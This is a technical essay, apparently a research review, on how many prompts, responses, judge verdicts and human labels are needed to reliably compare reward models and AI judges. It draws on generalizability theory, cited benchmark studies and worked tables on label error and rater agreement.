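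The Spearman–Brown formula uses φ, the reliability of a single verdict, to calculate the reliability of an average of several verdicts. If φ were 0.5, for example, averaging five verdicts would give a reliability of 0.83, and averaging seven would give 0.88. Estimating φ requires more than one verdict per response, because with only one, a criterion that separates good responses from bad ones looks the same as one on which the judge answers at random. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, more than 40 percent of the criteria were unstable.

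The trained language models improved as the number of verdicts rose to five. Going from five to seven took 40 percent more judge calls, changed the results by at most 0.54 points, and made them worse in three of four settings. The researchers measured the performance of the trained models, not the accuracy of the judge, and their method also discarded unreliable criteria, so these results do not establish a rule that five verdicts are enough for an evaluation.

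A more repeatable judge is not necessarily a better one. When Yin and colleagues made the judge always choose the most likely next word, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15 percent. Repeatability can also be an artefact of the software. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8 percent of the repeated judgments were at first stored copies of the original reply, which made the judges appear to have no randomness. Duplicate response identifiers revealed the problem.

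Wang measured how much repetition can help when language models answer questions. The noise in a comparison between two models comes from the choice of questions and from the randomness in the models' answers. On MATH500, with 1,000 answers to each question, the standard error from the answers was about twice that from the questions, so averaging over many answers would cut the total standard error by more than half. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, pairing and averaging together reduced the smallest significant difference from about 12 points to between 2 and 4.

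A reward model that outputs a number has no answer noise. Wang's rule of p(1 − p) includes that noise, so it may overstate the variance for two such models, but probably not by much. At 68 percent accuracy the rule gives a variance of 0.22, and even the retrained copies had a variance close to that.

### Variance studies of other AI evaluations

*FLAVOURBENCH* (Chen and Hayretci, 2026) tested 27 language models on 534 cooking tasks. In each task, a model chooses three of eight ingredients, for example to replace another ingredient, and is scored from a table that food-pairing software produced in advance. The generalizability coefficient was 0.936, and Chen and Hayretci estimate that 329 tasks would be enough for a coefficient of 0.90.

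Their data also allow a test of the theory. The benchmark has two separately built halves of 267 tasks. A coefficient of 0.936 for the whole benchmark implies 0.88 for each half, so scores on the two halves should correlate at about 0.88, and the observed correlation was 0.89.

When Chen and Hayretci drew random samples of 270 tasks, the leading model kept first place in only 46.1 percent of them. That figure is probably too high, because every sample overlaps with the full test that determined the leader. After correction for multiple testing, only 101 of the 351 differences between models were significant. The top models' scores are close together relative to the measurement error. The published scores have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points, so a coefficient of 0.936 implies a relative standard error of about one point. The top two models are 0.1 points apart, and the top five are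 within 1.4.

The coefficient is high largely because the weaker models are included. Without the lowest-scoring model, it would be about 0.90. Among the 16 models in the top statistical group, it would be about 0.5 if the error is the same size for them. The 0.5 is the more relevant figure for someone choosing between leading models.

Chen and Hayretci changed the answer key by rescoring the same choices with three other versions of the food-pairing software. These versions agreed with the original on the best combination in only 28 to 38 percent of tasks, but the overall ranking stayed similar. Noisy labels in reward model benchmarks may also have little effect on the overall ranking, provided that the errors don't favour particular models.

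Cooking tasks need little software around the model, but many other tests need a lot. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* covers tests in which a language model works through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Most of the data come from nine benchmarks with two or three scaffolds each. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold were very reliable, with coefficients from 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves, meant to hold for other scaffolds too, had coefficients from 0.148 to 0.841, and an unlimited number of tasks would have added at most 0.097. (These coefficients are on a log-odds scale, so they aren't directly comparable with those for accuracy.)

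Reward models don't use scaffolds, but relying on a single writer or a single judge limits a benchmark's reliability in the same way. The paper also projects that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. This supports averaging several reward model benchmarks, although a small one such as JudgeBench adds a lot of error.

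Wording can also act as a shared condition. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes, which are meant to read a property of a language model from its internal activity. With the same wording around every test item, the coefficient for comparing models was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. This is an extreme case, and nothing in the reward model studies suggests an effect that large.

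For labels from AI judges, *Ask Which, Not How Good* has more encouraging results than its headline finding about ceilings, which came from a panel of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak. With only the six current-generation judges, a single judge could pass 0.8 on three of the four benchmarks, and the ceiling on the fourth, MT-Bench, rose from 0.600 to 0.798. When judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each from 0 to 5, the ceiling reached 0.986. Most reward model benchmarks also use comparisons, so disagreement between competent AI judges may affect those benchmarks' rankings less than the scoring results suggest. However, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first, so each pair needs to be judged in both orders.

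### How uncertain the coefficient is

*Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that averages can hide large effects on individual models. Across six language models and four safety benchmarks, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes. But on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These two changes average close to zero, but they shifted the difference between the models' scores by more than 35 points. The coefficient for the combined safety score was 0.251, at the centre of the very wide interval mentioned earlier.

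Testing more models narrows the interval. The intervals below are for an estimated Eρ² of 0.90 and assume many prompts and normally distributed true accuracies.

| Reward models tested | 95 percent interval for Eρ² |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 to 0.99 |
| 27 | 0.84 to 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| 188 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

These intervals are too narrow if many of the models are near-copies of each other, which is likely for a list of 188 reward models built on a few base models.

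Estimates of measurement error are much more precise than estimates of the variance between systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimated the smallest detectable difference to within about 7 percent either way, but its interval for the variance between systems was wider than 100 percent of the estimate. When there are few models to test, the error, σ(δ), is therefore the better figure to report, and the generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is a rough guide.

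A few writers or judges can also be enough to estimate the errors that affect a ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gives a worked example with simulated data, in which three AI models rate 120 responses. The estimated variance in how strict the raters are was 0.077, but it was very imprecise, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The estimated variance in how differently they order the responses was 0.154, with an interval from 0.126 to 0.191. This second estimate is more precise because it draws on all 120 responses, while the estimate for strictness draws on only three raters. Its precision assumes that raters outside the study resemble these three.

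### The data a full study would need

No full generalizability study of a standard reward model benchmark appears to exist as of December 2026. *Ask Which, Not How Good* comes closest, but it ranks the systems that write responses, not the reward models that score them. A study of reward models could look like this (the sizes are illustrative):

- 40 reward models with different base models and training data, all run through the same scoring software
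- 300 prompts, each answered by the same four language models
- four responses from each writer to each prompt, arranged as two pairs that have no response in common
- two independent labels for each pair
- three wordings of each prompt

This design produces 4,800 responses, 2,400 pairs and 4,800 labels. Because every writer answers every prompt, an evaluator can distinguish a reward model's preference for certain writers from its strengths on certain prompts. The second pair and second label make it possible to separate components that a single pair or label would leave combined. Rewording needs no new labels as long as the meaning stays the same. The reward models would have to produce 576,000 scores, but the labels would probably cost far more if people wrote them.

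Four writers can be enough, because with 40 reward models they give 39 × 3 = 117 independent pieces of information about the interaction between models and writers. In practice, a strong writer will often get all four responses to a prompt right, leaving no better and worse response to pair. Moderately difficult prompts reduce this problem, and a mixed model can handle the missing pairs that remain. Retraining matters only for claims about training methods, so it can be studied in a separate experiment with several runs of a few methods.

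Some of the work could start with existing data, because the correctness part of PPE already has labelled responses from four writers. Scoring them with a few dozen reward models would give a first estimate of the interaction between models and writers, and of how much a second pair per prompt adds. This analysis would not cover human raters, and because PPE drew its prompts separately for each writer, it couldn't fully separate the writer's effect on an individual prompt from the effect of the prompt itself.

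## Experiments on prompts versus responses per prompt

A study like that would also show how best to divide a budget between prompts and responses. So far the most direct evidence comes from a simulation in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), which tested which kind of test set best predicts how well a language model performs after it is optimised against a reward model. Nobody can collect human preferences millions of times, so the researchers used one reward model in their place.

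### Ten reward models, each treated as the truth

The experiment had four steps:

1. Combine about 112,000 preference comparisons from public datasets, and make ten versions of the training data with a different share of the labels flipped in each.
2. Train one reward model on each version, always starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
3. Optimise that same language model against each reward model in two ways. One is best-of-n with n = 1,280, which took about 35 million scored responses. The other is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.
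4. Treat one reward model as the truth, and call it golden. Measure how accurate the other nine are by its verdicts, and how good their optimised language models are by its scores. Repeat with each of the ten as the golden model, which gives 90 pairs.

The outcome is the share of the possible improvement that a language model achieves. In an invented example, if optimising against the golden model raises the average golden score from 0 to 2, and optimising against another reward model raises it from 0 to 1.5, the second language model achieves 75 percent of the possible improvement. Wen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome, which is 1 if both rank all the pairs in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

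On RewardBench's 2,733 distinct prompts, the researchers compared test sets with two and with five newly sampled responses per prompt:

| Test set | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses, one pair | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five responses, ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| RewardBench's original pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |

The ± figures show how much the correlation varied over 64 redraws of the responses. Using five responses per prompt raised the average correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03 but cut the variation by more than half. Someone building a benchmark gets a single draw, so the lower variation probably matters more than the higher average. Seven other measures of ranking quality gave similar results to accuracy, with correlations between 0.650 and 0.677 for best-of-n. An eighth, which measures whether a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, had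 almost no predictive value.

The 90 pairs contain much less information than 90 independent observations, because each reward model appears in 18 of them and all the PPO results come from ten optimised language models. With ten independent observations, a correlation of 0.65 would have a 95 percent interval from about 0 to 0.9. The comparison between two and five responses is more precise than that because both test sets involve the same models, but the ± figures don't include the variation from using other reward models or repeating the training. An appendix reports results for different strengths of a penalty that keeps PPO close to the original language model. With the penalty at zero, as in the main experiment, RewardBench accuracy had a correlation of 0.484 with the PPO outcome instead of 0.610. That difference is several times larger than the gain from extra responses.

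Ten reward models is a normal number for this kind of work, given the cost of training. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* used nine in PPE's policy training.

### Three ways to compare the designs

The comparison in the table gives the five-response design an advantage, because it has 2.5 times as many responses and ten times as many pairs. Wen and colleagues therefore ran two more comparisons with fixed budgets.

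The first experiment compared designs with the same total number of responses. A total of 5,000, for example, could be two responses to each of 2,500 prompts or five to each of 1,000. Having more responses per prompt generally predicted the outcome better, though the advantage shrank as the total grew and the correlation approached a ceiling. More responses per prompt also helped when the researchers optimised a different language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. But the designs still differ in their number of comparisons. In the example, two responses per prompt give 2,500 pairs to label, while five give 10,000.

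The second budget fixed the number of judgments. A simulated annotator compared two responses at a time and sometimes made mistakes, with

P(prefers the better response) = 1 / [1 + exp(−gap/0.5)]

where the gap is the difference in golden score. The annotator is right 73 percent of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 98 percent of the time when it is 2. A sorting algorithm chose which responses to compare and turned the verdicts into a full ranking. Under this budget, more responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, but with few judgments to spend the benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew. For PPO there was no significant advantage. The conference slides by Wen and colleagues say that with a fixed budget, more responses are more effective than more prompts, which is too strong for the PPO result.

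The equal-responses budget is realistic for mathematics and code benchmarks, where an answer key or a unit test can label any number of responses almost for free. The equal-judgments budget is closer to reality if people have to read and compare the responses.

### Comparing the results with the theory

The decision study favoured one pair on each of as many prompts as possible, assuming that new prompts cost nothing extra and that each comparison needs its own label. The second assumption does not hold under Wen and colleagues' budget, which fixes the total number of responses. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of responses.

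But those pairs overlap. If results on two pairs that share a response have a correlation of ρ, and pairs with no response in common are otherwise unrelated, the k responses are worth

[k(k − 1)/2] / [1 + 2(k − 2)ρ]

separate pairs from that prompt. Going from one pair to ten reduced the variance across redraws by a factor of about 6.8 in Wen and colleagues' table, for both best-of-n and PPO. If the same factor applies to accuracy itself, ten overlapping pairs did the work of about seven separate ones, and ρ was about 0.08.

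The next table combines that value with the invented variance components from the decision study (0.02 for the interaction between models and prompts, and 0.08 within prompts). It assumes an efficient sorting method, which needs at most 1, 3, 7 and 16 judgments to rank two, three, five and eight responses, respectively.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts from 2,000 responses | Relative error, in points | Prompts from 1,000 judgments | Relative error, in points |
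|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 667 | 0.87 | 333 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.89 | 143 | 1.49 |
| 8 | 250 | 1.01 | 62 | 2.03 |

For a fixed number of responses, three to five per prompt are slightly better than two in theory, which agrees with the experiment. For a fixed number of judgments, two should be better in theory, yet Wen and colleagues found that using more did no harm and even brought a small gain for best-of-n. This is likely in part because their ten reward models were near-copies that differed only in label noise. Such models probably have few prompt-specific strengths, so using fewer prompts does little harm. But even without any interaction between models and prompts, the five-response design would only match the two-response design, with an error of 1.02 points.

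The rest of the gap may arise because the theory predicts how precisely a test set measures accuracy, while Wen and colleagues measured how well accuracy predicts the performance of an optimised language model. A full ranking may also contain cleaner labels than those assumed in the table, since a noisy annotator mostly confuses responses that are close in quality. Real leaderboards include reward models with different designs and training data, so I expect prompts to matter more there than in this experiment.

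Extra responses also can't make up for subjects that the prompts leave out. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-n outcome on mathematics, while accuracy on code prompts correlated with that outcome at only 0.24.

### RETA: 256 responses to each of 100 prompts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, went much further towards responses. Their metric, RETA, asks how good the responses are that a reward model puts in its top share η, such as the top quarter. For each prompt,

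RETA(η) = average quality of the top share η / average quality of all responses

and the final figure is the mean over prompts. Random selection gives 1. In the main benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and GPT-4 rated every response ten times to give a quality score. The labels cost $199. After that, testing another reward model needs no new labels.

The definition assumes an unlimited supply of responses, so the researchers have to estimate the limit from 256 responses. They draw a random subset of n responses, take the quarter that the reward model scores highest, and average the quality of those responses. They repeat this 200 times for every n from about 121 to 201, then average the results. A smaller n would give a poor estimate of where the top quarter begins, while an n close to 256 would use nearly the same set each time, so the result would depend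 on chance variation in a single sample.

The estimates settled quickly as n grew, apart from some instability above 250. The 100 prompts stayed the same throughout, so this shows convergence only in the number of responses. Halving the error from the choice of prompts would take 400 prompts. Dividing by the average quality makes the metric less sensitive to which prompts are in the set, but it can't correct for a reward model's particular strengths on those prompts. Under the invented components, the relative error in pairwise accuracy on 100 prompts would stay above 1.4 points however many responses each had. The same 25,600 responses, split into one pair for each of 12,800 prompts, would bring it down to 0.3 points.

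A large set of responses per prompt can show how a reward model behaves under strong selection, which two per prompt cannot. The small model Deberta-0.3B was among the best at picking the top quarter, scoring 1.061 against 1.063 for the leader, Starling-7B. Perfect selection would have scored 1.184. But Deberta's choices got worse as η approached zero, so it could recognise a group of good responses but could not find the best few. RAFT-3B had the highest accuracy on the existing human-labelled pairs, at 83 percent, but came ninth of ten on RETA. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data had leaked into its training.

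The researchers prefer averaging over the top quarter of responses (64 per prompt) to judging only the top response, because judging only the top response gave unstable rankings. On one ranking measure, their model RM5H-7B was seventh of ten when judged by its first choice and second when judged by its second choice. But with 100 prompts, each of these rankings uses only 100 selected responses per model, so instability is to be expected. Averaging over the top 64 reduces the noise, but it no longer measures the first choice alone, which is all a best-of-n system shows its user. For such a system, more prompts would be the better remedy.

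### What a best-of-four decision needs

Testing one response per prompt can't show whether a model can choose between responses, no matter how many prompts are used. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Two responses came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The dataset already included a quality score for each response.

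Across all 20,000 responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality scores, but within prompts the correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the quality scores. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the judge's scores reflected this, but knowing which prompts have better responses doesn't help to choose among four responses to the same prompt.

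Landesberg measured the value of those choices as recovery:

recovery = (quality of chosen response − average quality) / (quality of best response − average quality)

with each quantity averaged over prompts first. The judge recovered 21.0 percent of the possible gain, and picked the best response on 31.6 percent of prompts.

There is a simple reason to expect a figure of that size. If scores and quality follow a joint bell curve within each prompt, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Five judges that Landesberg compared on about 500 prompts come close to this rule:

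| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Pairwise benchmarks avoid the worst of this problem, since they only compare responses to the same prompt. Part of the judge's failure also doesn't apply to reward models with a numerical output. The judge, GPT-5, used only about 20 different scores, so 66.5 percent of pairs were tied and chance often decided the winner. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised recovery from 21 to 61 percent on 7,000 pairs. However, in a small test on 40 prompts, comparing all four responses with each other did worse than scoring them separately, at 69 percent versus 80 percent.

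Measuring recovery precisely also takes many prompts. With all 5,000, the 95 percent interval ran from 18.9 to 23.3 percent. With labels for only a tenth of the prompts, it ran from 17.3 to 29.1 percent. Landesberg also ran a pilot in which one language model wrote all four responses, as in most real best-of-n systems, and found a recovery of just 2.2 percent. But the pilot had only 24 prompts. If recovery varies between prompts as much as in the main study, the pilot's margin of error is about 30 percentage points either way, so it is weak evidence on whether selecting among one model's responses is harder.

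### How far apart the responses should be

A comparison between a good response and a terrible one mostly shows that a reward model isn't broken. Collecting more such pairs would only measure more precisely how well the model does the easy task of telling them apart. Landesberg's dataset includes a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Adding it to the other four raised the judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21 to 67 percent, although the judge was no better at choosing among the similar responses.

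How difficult the test pairs should be depends on how the reward model will be used. Wen and colleagues sorted the responses to each prompt by golden score and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs that matched a middle-ranked response with a lower-ranked one. For PPO, the best pairs matched a response near the top with one from the middle. The researchers attribute this to PPO changing the language model more, so that it writes higher-ranking responses, which the reward model then has to tell apart.

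Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give a mathematical reason why some ranking errors do little harm in training. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the tendency to write a response at a rate of

(probability of the response) × (its reward − the current average reward)

A response that the language model writes once in 1,000 tries therefore has a hundredth of the influence of an equally rewarded one that it writes once in ten. If two responses both score below the average, training pushes the model away from both, so their order hardly matters. Some errors help, because underrating a mediocre but common response can stop the model from settling on it. Shang and colleagues weighted ranking errors by their likely harm, and the resulting accuracy usually predicted training results better than unweighted accuracy did, though the correlation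 was still weak in some cases.

### One writer or many

That argument suggests testing a reward model on responses from the language model it will train. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) supports this, finding that reward models taught a language model poorly when they were accurate on other models' responses but not on its own. The benefit was much less clear in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Accuracy on the trained model's own responses gave the highest correlation of the four response sources for PPO (0.648) but the lowest for best-of-n (0.644). Reward models that differ only in label noise probably rank in the same order whoever writes the responses, but those with different weaknesses may not, which would make the two results compatible.

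A benchmark for general use has no single language model to match. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of choosing responses to 500 mathematics problems. They tested 14 reward models with each design. To be counted as accurate on a problem, a reward model had to score every correct response above every wrong one. They then measured how well accuracy predicted overoptimisation, the gap that opens between a reward model's scores and true quality as selection becomes stronger. In the table, r² is the share of the variation in overoptimisation that accuracy explains.

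| Correct responses | Wrong responses | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One by a human | One by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.032 |
| One by GPT-4o | One by Gemma-2-27B | 0.497 |
| One by GPT-4o | One by Qwen1.5-7B | 0.683 |
| One by GPT-4o | One by a random model | 0.820 |
| One by GPT-4o | Three styles of one GPT-4o response | 0.214 |
| One by GPT-4o | Three by random models | 0.915 |
| One by GPT-4o | Nine by random models | 0.936 |
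| Three by random models | Three by random models | 0.943 |

(GPT-4o's correct responses are rewritten human solutions.)

Adding responses from other models helped, but increasing the number of wrong responses from three to nine made little further difference. With only 14 reward models, an r² of 0.820 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 0.9, so the order of the last few designs is uncertain. The difference between three rewritten versions of one response and three responses from different models is too large to be chance. This affects how to count RM-Bench's nine pairs per prompt, which come from stylistic variants of this kind. They test whether style skews a reward model's scores but add few new errors to detect. JudgeBench, as *Diffusion Reward Models* describes it, has a related limitation because GPT-4o wrote all the responses in one of its sets and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all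 those in the other.

The first row of the table uses the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and its r² is close to zero. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), machine-written versions averaged 407, and the wrong responses were also longer than the human solutions, so a reward model could do well just by preferring short answers. RewardBench's original pairs nevertheless gave the highest best-of-n correlation in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Their reward models came from the same base model and nearly the same data, so they probably shared any preference about length, which would do little to change their ranking. Kim and colleagues tested public reward models from many developers, and those models differ in their preferences.

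A test set that predicts overoptimisation very well isn't necessarily the best predictor of a trained model's performance. In Kim and colleagues' results, one design explained nearly 90 percent of the differences in overoptimisation but only 74 percent of the differences in PPO performance, where another design explained more than 83 percent. Averaging over all pairs tended to suit PPO better than the strict rule used in the table, which suited best-of-n. Both rules can be applied to the same responses and labels, so a benchmark that publishes its scores for every response lets users choose the rule that fits their use.

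## How many human judgments each comparison needs

The sample-size formulas for comparing two reward models assumed that every label is correct, but human labels are often wrong. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between asking several raters about each pair and labelling more pairs once each. Labelling more pairs is usually better for telling two reward models apart.

### What random label errors do

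Let ε be the label error rate, the share of comparisons whose label names the worse response, and let a be a reward model's true accuracy. If errors fall at random, the model gets a hit in two ways. It can prefer the better response when the label is right, with probability a(1 − ε), or prefer the worse response when the label is wrong, with probability (1 − a)ε. The sum is

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε)a

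With a label error rate ε of 20 percent, models with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent have measured accuracies of 74 and 68 percent, and even a perfect model scores only 80 percent. The gap between the two models shrinks from ten points to six because label errors multiply it by 1 − 2ε.

The discordance rate doesn't change, because exactly one of two disagreeing models matches the label even when the label is wrong. The number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the discordance rate divided by the square of the gap, so that number grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table applies this to an invented true gap of two points with a discordance rate of 0.20.

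| Label error rate | Measured gap, in points | Growth factor | Comparisons for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 6,100 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 10,900 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 6.3 | 24,500 |

Labeling errors affect the gap between two models only on comparisons where the models disagree, and people probably find those comparisons harder to judge. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If 10 percent of all labels are wrong, but 25 percent are wrong where the models disagree, the evaluator needs four times as many comparisons as with error-free labels, not the 1.6 times implied by the overall error rate.

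The same effect appears when the evaluator collects labels only where the models disagree. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studies how many judgments it takes to find out which of two generative models people prefer. If people choose the better model's response with probability ½ + m, detecting the difference with 90 percent power takes about 2.63/m² judgments. The same formula applies to pairs on which two reward models disagree. If they disagree on 10 percent of all pairs and their true accuracies differ by two points, the better model is right on 60 percent of the disputed pairs, so 263 labels are enough. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, it appears to be right on only 56 percent, and the number of labels needed rises to 731. Both counts are best cases, because Lee leaves out ties and assumes independent judgments.

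### Errors that favour one model

Random errors make a real difference harder to see, but they don't reverse it on average. Errors that follow a pattern can.

In an invented example, models A and B disagree on 200 of 1,000 comparisons, and in each of those A scores the longer response higher and B the shorter. The shorter response is better in 110 of the 200, so B is two percentage points more accurate overall. The raters also favor longer responses, and they mislabel 20 percent of the disputed pairs in which the shorter response is better and 5 percent of the others. The labels then agree with B on 88 + 4.5 = 92.5 pairs and with A on 107.5, so A appears to lead by 1.5 points. If the errors had been random at the same overall rate, about 13 percent of the disputed pairs, B would still have led by about 1.5 points.

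With 100,000 comparisons, A would have the same false lead and a much smaller error bar. Extra raters may not help either, because if most people prefer the padded answer to a particular question, a majority vote will still produce the wrong label.

Some reward models do rely on length. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0 and 50 percent of the labels. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 with half of them swapped, which left no information about quality in the labels. A poorly trained reward model may therefore rely on length, and raters who also prefer longer responses would give it credit for that. An evaluator can check for this problem by calculating accuracy separately for pairs in which the response labelled better is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.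 If the two accuracies differ greatly for one reward model but not for another, the labels may favour one of them.

### One label on many pairs or three on fewer

Suppose each rater is right 80 percent of the time and the raters' errors are independent. A majority vote of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The vote cuts the label error rate from 20 percent to 10.4 percent, but each pair now needs three labels. The table compares ways to use 9,000 labels in the earlier example, where the true gap is two points and the discordance rate is 0.20.

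| Design | Pairs | Measured gap, in points | Standard error, in points | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 9,000 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 72% |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 3,880 | 1.6 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Three labels per pair | 3,000 | 1.6 | 0.82 | 49% |

For a fixed number of labels, collecting one label per pair is clearly best. Collecting three per pair makes each pair's verdict less noisy but covers only a third as many pairs, so the overall measurement is much less precise. Matching the statistical power of single labels would take about 1.7 times as many labels. Two raters agree 68 percent of the time, and a third rater can't change the majority verdict when they do. Calling in the third rater only when the first two disagree therefore saves labels, but it is still less efficient than collecting one label per pair.

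This result doesn't depend on the 80 percent. A vote of three multiplies the factor 1 − 2ε by 1 + 2ε(1 − ε), so each pair is worth [1 + 2ε(1 − ε)]² times as much as a pair with one label. That multiple is 1.74 at an error rate of 20 percent and can't exceed 2.25 even when raters are close to guessing, but the vote always takes three times as many labels.

The calculation assumes that pairs cost nothing. If producing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, three labels per pair are better value at this error rate. Pairs could cost that much when experts write the prompts or the responses, but they seldom do when a language model generates everything. An evaluator who has run out of suitable pairs can improve the measurement only by adding labels. Certifying an absolute level of accuracy requires cleaner labels or a correction for their errors.

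Votes also help less than the formula suggests when some pairs are much harder than others. Suppose raters are right 95 percent of the time on half the pairs and 65 percent on the rest. The average is still 80 percent, but a majority vote of three raters is right only 85.6 percent of the time, because raters tend to be wrong on the same pairs.

Averaging many raters makes more sense when each item needs a dependable score. In *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026), people rated the creativity of drawings by AI models. Agreement between single raters was only 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average of 12 ratings reached a reliability of 0.80, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. The researchers also trained an automatic scorer on individual drawings, so accurate scores for each drawing were useful. A comparison of two reward models doesn't need that accuracy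 on any single pair.

### How often raters agree

The label error rate is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing which response is really better. For questions of taste, "better" can mean the response that most people in the relevant population would prefer. If 70 percent prefer one response, a randomly chosen rater has a 30 percent chance of picking the other. That rater hasn't made a mistake, but the label affects the scores in the same way as an error.

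Agreement between raters is easy to observe and gives an estimate of ε. Two independent raters with the same error rate agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Rearranging gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2 × agreement − 1. The number of comparisons the evaluator needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², which equals 1/(2 × agreement − 1). When the two verdicts are equally common, 2 × agreement − 1 is kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, so an evaluator can calculate the growth factor from a published kappa as 1/κ.

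| Agreement between two raters | Implied label error rate | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.7 |
| 71% | 18% | 2.4 |
| 60% | 28% | 5.0 |

These growth factors are minimums when some pairs are harder than others. In the example with easy and hard pairs, raters would agree 72.5 percent of the time, which implies an error rate of 16 percent, although the actual average is 20 percent.

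*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports the largest of the recent agreement studies covered here. Three experts independently labelled each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Two experts agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.428, so an evaluation with one label per pair needs at least 2.3 times as many comparisons as one with perfect labels. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts, so an evaluator would need about 45 percent more comparisons in the arts than in law and regulation for the same precision.

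The paper treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, but the true bound is usually higher. A model that always chose the response most experts prefer would agree with one expert more often than two experts agree with each other, because only the expert's label would be noisy. If experts erred equally often on every pair, the model would match a single label 83 percent of the time and the majority of three labels 92 percent of the time. The 71.4 percent bound would hold only if experts agreed perfectly on some pairs and split evenly on all the others. The paper's model scored 65.7 percent, so it may have more room to improve than the paper suggests.

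In *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,331 pairs of responses to legal questions, human agreement was around 80 percent in a double-blind check. The check covered only about 67 pairs (5 percent), so the true rate could be from 70 to 90 percent and the growth factor from 1.3 to 2.5.

People also answer inconsistently when they repeat a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68.0 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and chance agreement is below 50 percent because participants could also answer "about the same". The researchers tested models only on the much-better comparisons. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the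 close calls, so the test is easier than ordinary use.

Much of the apparent disagreement between raters is about whether one answer is better at all. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people judged 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers dropped the person who agreed least with the others, the overall agreement coefficient was 0.47. In 63 percent of the remaining disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. Forcing raters to choose would turn many of those ties into nearly random choices, so letting them mark a tie is useful even if the evaluator later excludes tied pairs from the accuracy calculation.

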